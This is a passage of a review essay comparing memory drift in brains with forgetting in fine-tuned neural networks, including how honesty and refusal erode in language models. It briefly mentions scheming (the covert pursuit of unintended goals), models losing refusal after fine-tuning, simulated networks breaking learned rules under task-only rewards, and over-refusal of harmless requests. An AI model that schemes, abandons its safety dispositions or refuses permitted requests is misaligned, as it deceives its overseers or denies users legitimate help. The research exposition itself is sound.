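Replay also preserved much of the geometry in the last three of the image network's four processing stages. Si and Qin scored how closely the table of similarities between images at one point in training matched the table at another, with 1 for a perfect match. In those three stages, the score was 0.87 to 0.97 after one more task and about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 more. The first stage scored only about 0.64 even after one more task.

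#### What happens when drift is penalized

Si and Qin then kept replay but added a penalty for changing the responses to a set of images from the first task. A stronger penalty reduced drift without harming accuracy on that task, but it made the network worse at learning new tasks.

This is better evidence that a fixed code conflicts with new learning than the comparison with weight anchoring, because all the networks used replay. But the penalty might have restricted learning in ways unrelated to drift, and Si and Qin acknowledge that another kind of anchor might impair learning less.

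Si and Qin also state several limits on their comparison of methods. The network received the task's identity during tests, so it had to choose among only five categories rather than all 100. The methods differed in how well they retained old tasks, how well they learned new ones, and how much they moved the weights, so differences in drift may reflect these factors as well as the type of protection. Si and Qin did not vary the order of the tasks. In the recurrent network, neither anchoring nor output preservation worked reliably enough to compare with replay.

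Like the correction in Raman and O'Leary's simulation, replay in these experiments relies on a record that never drifts, in this case the stored examples and their correct answers.

### Drift as a byproduct

Before Si and Qin's experiments, van der Veldt and colleagues predicted that methods that hold weights in place would suppress drift, whereas replay, output preservation, and methods that confine new learning to the null space of old tasks would allow it. In their view, replay or one of the other methods protects the old tasks, and drift is a byproduct that does not protect them.

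They also connect drift to a second problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on a long series of tasks gradually becomes worse at learning new ones. Researchers can counter this by resetting some weights toward their starting values or by adding noise, which resembles synaptic turnover. On its own, this would erode performance on old tasks. Combined with replay, it should keep performance stable while the code changes, because replay keeps correcting the errors that the altered weights introduce.

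Si and Qin's results support the prediction about which methods allow drift, but they leave open whether drift itself helps learning. New learning must change some weights, which usually alters the code for old tasks too, so a penalty on drift could impair learning even if drift had no benefit. To test whether drift itself helps, Si and Qin propose comparing networks that drift by different amounts but match in old-task performance, new-task performance and the distance their weights have moved.

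Evidence from animals does not fully fit the comparison either. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work suggesting that learning additional tasks speeds up drift in artificial networks, whereas Elyasaf and colleagues found that new experience slowed it in mice. The mice explored new places but did not have to learn anything the experimenters could score, so this may not be the same kind of learning as in the networks.

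### Trained dispositions in language models

Researchers can study dispositions closer to human values in language models, which are networks that learn to predict text. Developers then train these models further to follow instructions, admit when they do not know something and refuse harmful requests. Developers or their customers often fine-tune the finished model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. This can weaken a disposition even if none of the new examples concern it.

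Such a loss counts as forgetting rather than drift, but the internal activity can still show whether the model has lost the information behind the disposition or only stopped using it.

#### Admitting ignorance

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on factual questions. Afterwards, it more often invented answers to questions it could not answer. To find out why, they trained a probe, a decoder that reads a model's internal activity, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones in the original model. The probe still worked well on the fine-tuned model. Honest answers also recovered substantially after only 60 updates of further training.

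Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still encoded the limits of its knowledge, but its answers no longer reflected them. In neuroscience terms, the readout changed even though the code persisted. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar pattern for information about who wrote a text. Probes transferred with little loss between models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but the models' use of the information changed.

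A successful probe does not prove that a model recognizes its own ignorance, because the probe may only be detecting different words in unanswerable questions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a study in which probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words, did no better than simple word counts and failed on new kinds of text. The rapid recovery is also hard to interpret without knowing how quickly a model that had never learned to admit ignorance would learn to do so.

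Shi and colleagues also tried to repair the model by returning selected neurons' weights to their earlier values and then adjusting them to fit the rest of the network. On five sets of questions separate from the fine-tuning data, the average score for identifying unanswerable questions rose from about 52 to 73 out of 100. Accuracy on the new task barely changed. The choice of neurons mattered, but less than the fixed-parameter account might suggest:

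| Neurons restored | Adjusted afterwards | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for honesty | Yes | 73 |
| Selected for honesty | No | 66 |
| Random | Yes | 65 |
| Random | No | 54 |

Restoring random neurons and adjusting them worked about as well as restoring the selected neurons without adjustment. Returning one particular set of weights to its old values was therefore not necessary for honest answers, although it helped.

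The probes in this experiment remained accurate, but fixed probes can lose accuracy as a network trains further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), their accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps, even though the information remained fully recoverable. Reversing a rotation of the code restored only about half of the lost accuracy. Restoring the rest required stretching or skewing the code, so its geometry had also changed.

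#### Refusing harmful requests

Other groups have tracked refusal through an internal direction associated with it. They compute this direction as the difference between the model's average activity for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. The angle between the directions computed before and after fine-tuning shows how far the direction has moved.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general conversations, none of them chosen to weaken refusal. They tested the models on separate sets of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. The share of requests the models failed to refuse rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. The refusal direction moved in all three models, most sharply early in training.

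To test whether this movement contributed to the loss, Du and colleagues penalized changes in how strongly the training examples activated the original direction. A strong penalty early in training lowered the three failure rates to 20%, 38% and 34% without hurting accuracy on reasoning problems. A strong penalty throughout training reduced failures further but harmed task performance, much as penalizing drift did in Si and Qin's networks.

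These results suggest that the direction matters, but the penalty also restricted other changes in the models' activity, and refusal was still weaker than before fine-tuning. The failure rate also does not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of refusal as catastrophic forgetting and compared some of the same remedies as Si and Qin. They fine-tuned three models on mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. All the continual-learning methods preserved refusal better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best was a form of replay that stores harmful requests with the original model's output scores and trains the fine-tuned model to match those scores. Each model learned only one new task after its safety training, so the comparison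 does not show how long the protection would last.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two models, Mistral and Llama 3, on three tasks in sequence: programming, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They added the same 500 replay examples to each task but used them in different ways. In one condition, the model learned from supplied refusals of harmful requests and compliant answers to harmless ones. In another, it learned to match the original model's output scores. A third condition combined the two.

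Training Mistral on supplied answers lowered its compliance with harmful requests by 51 percentage points compared with the original model, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous by 53 points. Training it to match the original model's outputs changed each rate by only about 5 points. Replay can therefore preserve a model's disposition, including its faults, or replace it, depending on which answers the model is trained to give.

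The refusal direction was a poor guide to behavior. In Mistral, training on supplied answers rotated it more than training to match the original outputs did, yet produced more refusals. In Llama, refusal after training on supplied answers largely persisted even when the researchers suppressed the model's new refusal direction, so it must have relied partly on activity outside the single direction they measured. This is evidence against treating the stability or movement of an internal direction as proof that a disposition has persisted or been lost.

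Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the replay examples and the main training settings the same across the replay conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning used a different number of updates, so they ran a control for that difference. They also tested harmful requests from three collections besides their main one. These requests were all in English, so the results do not show whether refusal was equally strong in German, the language of one of the new tasks.

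#### Compassion and rules of conduct

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested a value that applies more broadly than refusal by training an eight-billion-parameter model on texts meant to instill compassion for animals. Later training in programming preserved this value, including in other languages, but training in general helpfulness weakened it. The same pattern appeared with a different helpfulness data set and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers.

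The paper suggests that helpfulness and compassion compete for the same internal representations. A simpler explanation is that helpfulness training rewards answers that focus on what the user wants, which leaves less reason to mention animals. Either way, the content of the new training seems to matter as well as its amount. The result comes from one model and one set of compassion texts.

A small simulation shows how quickly a new objective can replace a learned rule. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks first learned conduct from human responses and then practiced in a setting that rewarded only completing the task. In networks that trained only on their latest experience, the probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.007 to above 0.99 within five encounters with each situation. With full replay of earlier experience, it stayed at or below 0.0001.

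Some dispositions in language models last longer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites a report that principles learned from documents persisted through later training for harmlessness. It also cites a study in which the effects of training against scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) weakened only slightly when developers went on to train the model's abilities. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether such properties generally survive further reinforcement learning. The harmlessness result is weak evidence that they do, because that training probably rewards much of the same behavior.

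Most of these tests used new questions of a familiar kind. A model could answer them correctly and still respond differently than before in a very different situation, as could the animal that had only met red, sweet-smelling fruit.

### How these networks differ from brains

An artificial network's weights do not change by themselves, so a stored model can go unused for years and then give the same responses without rehearsal or repair. Its dispositions fit the fixed-parameter account until someone trains it further. Synapses have no comparable resting state, since many continue to change when researchers block activity. Drift from continued training therefore shows that learning alone can cause drift, but not how much of the drift in a brain comes from learning.

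Developers also usually separate training from use. A typical language model answers questions with fixed weights, and its responses vary within a conversation because its input includes the earlier text. A mouse, by contrast, can learn on every run through a maze, so the activity that produces its behavior can also change its synapses. This allows repair during use, but it also means that any experience can alter the circuit.

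The developers also choose the objective, so they know exactly what it is. They can add old examples, preserve old outputs or anchor weights. If they reward only a new task, the objective protects an earlier disposition only to the extent that it overlaps with that task. An animal's hunger, fear and social needs continue to influence learning in every setting, and neuroscientists do not know what objective, if any, its synaptic changes collectively serve.

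An artificial network would be a closer model of the brain if its weights fluctuated constantly, it learned during use and it had no permanent store of examples. Researchers could give such a network a preference, stop rewarding choices that matched it and later block the network's internal replay. If the preference lasted until replay was blocked and then faded, they would know that replay had maintained it. They could also measure from the weights how much of the original solution remained.
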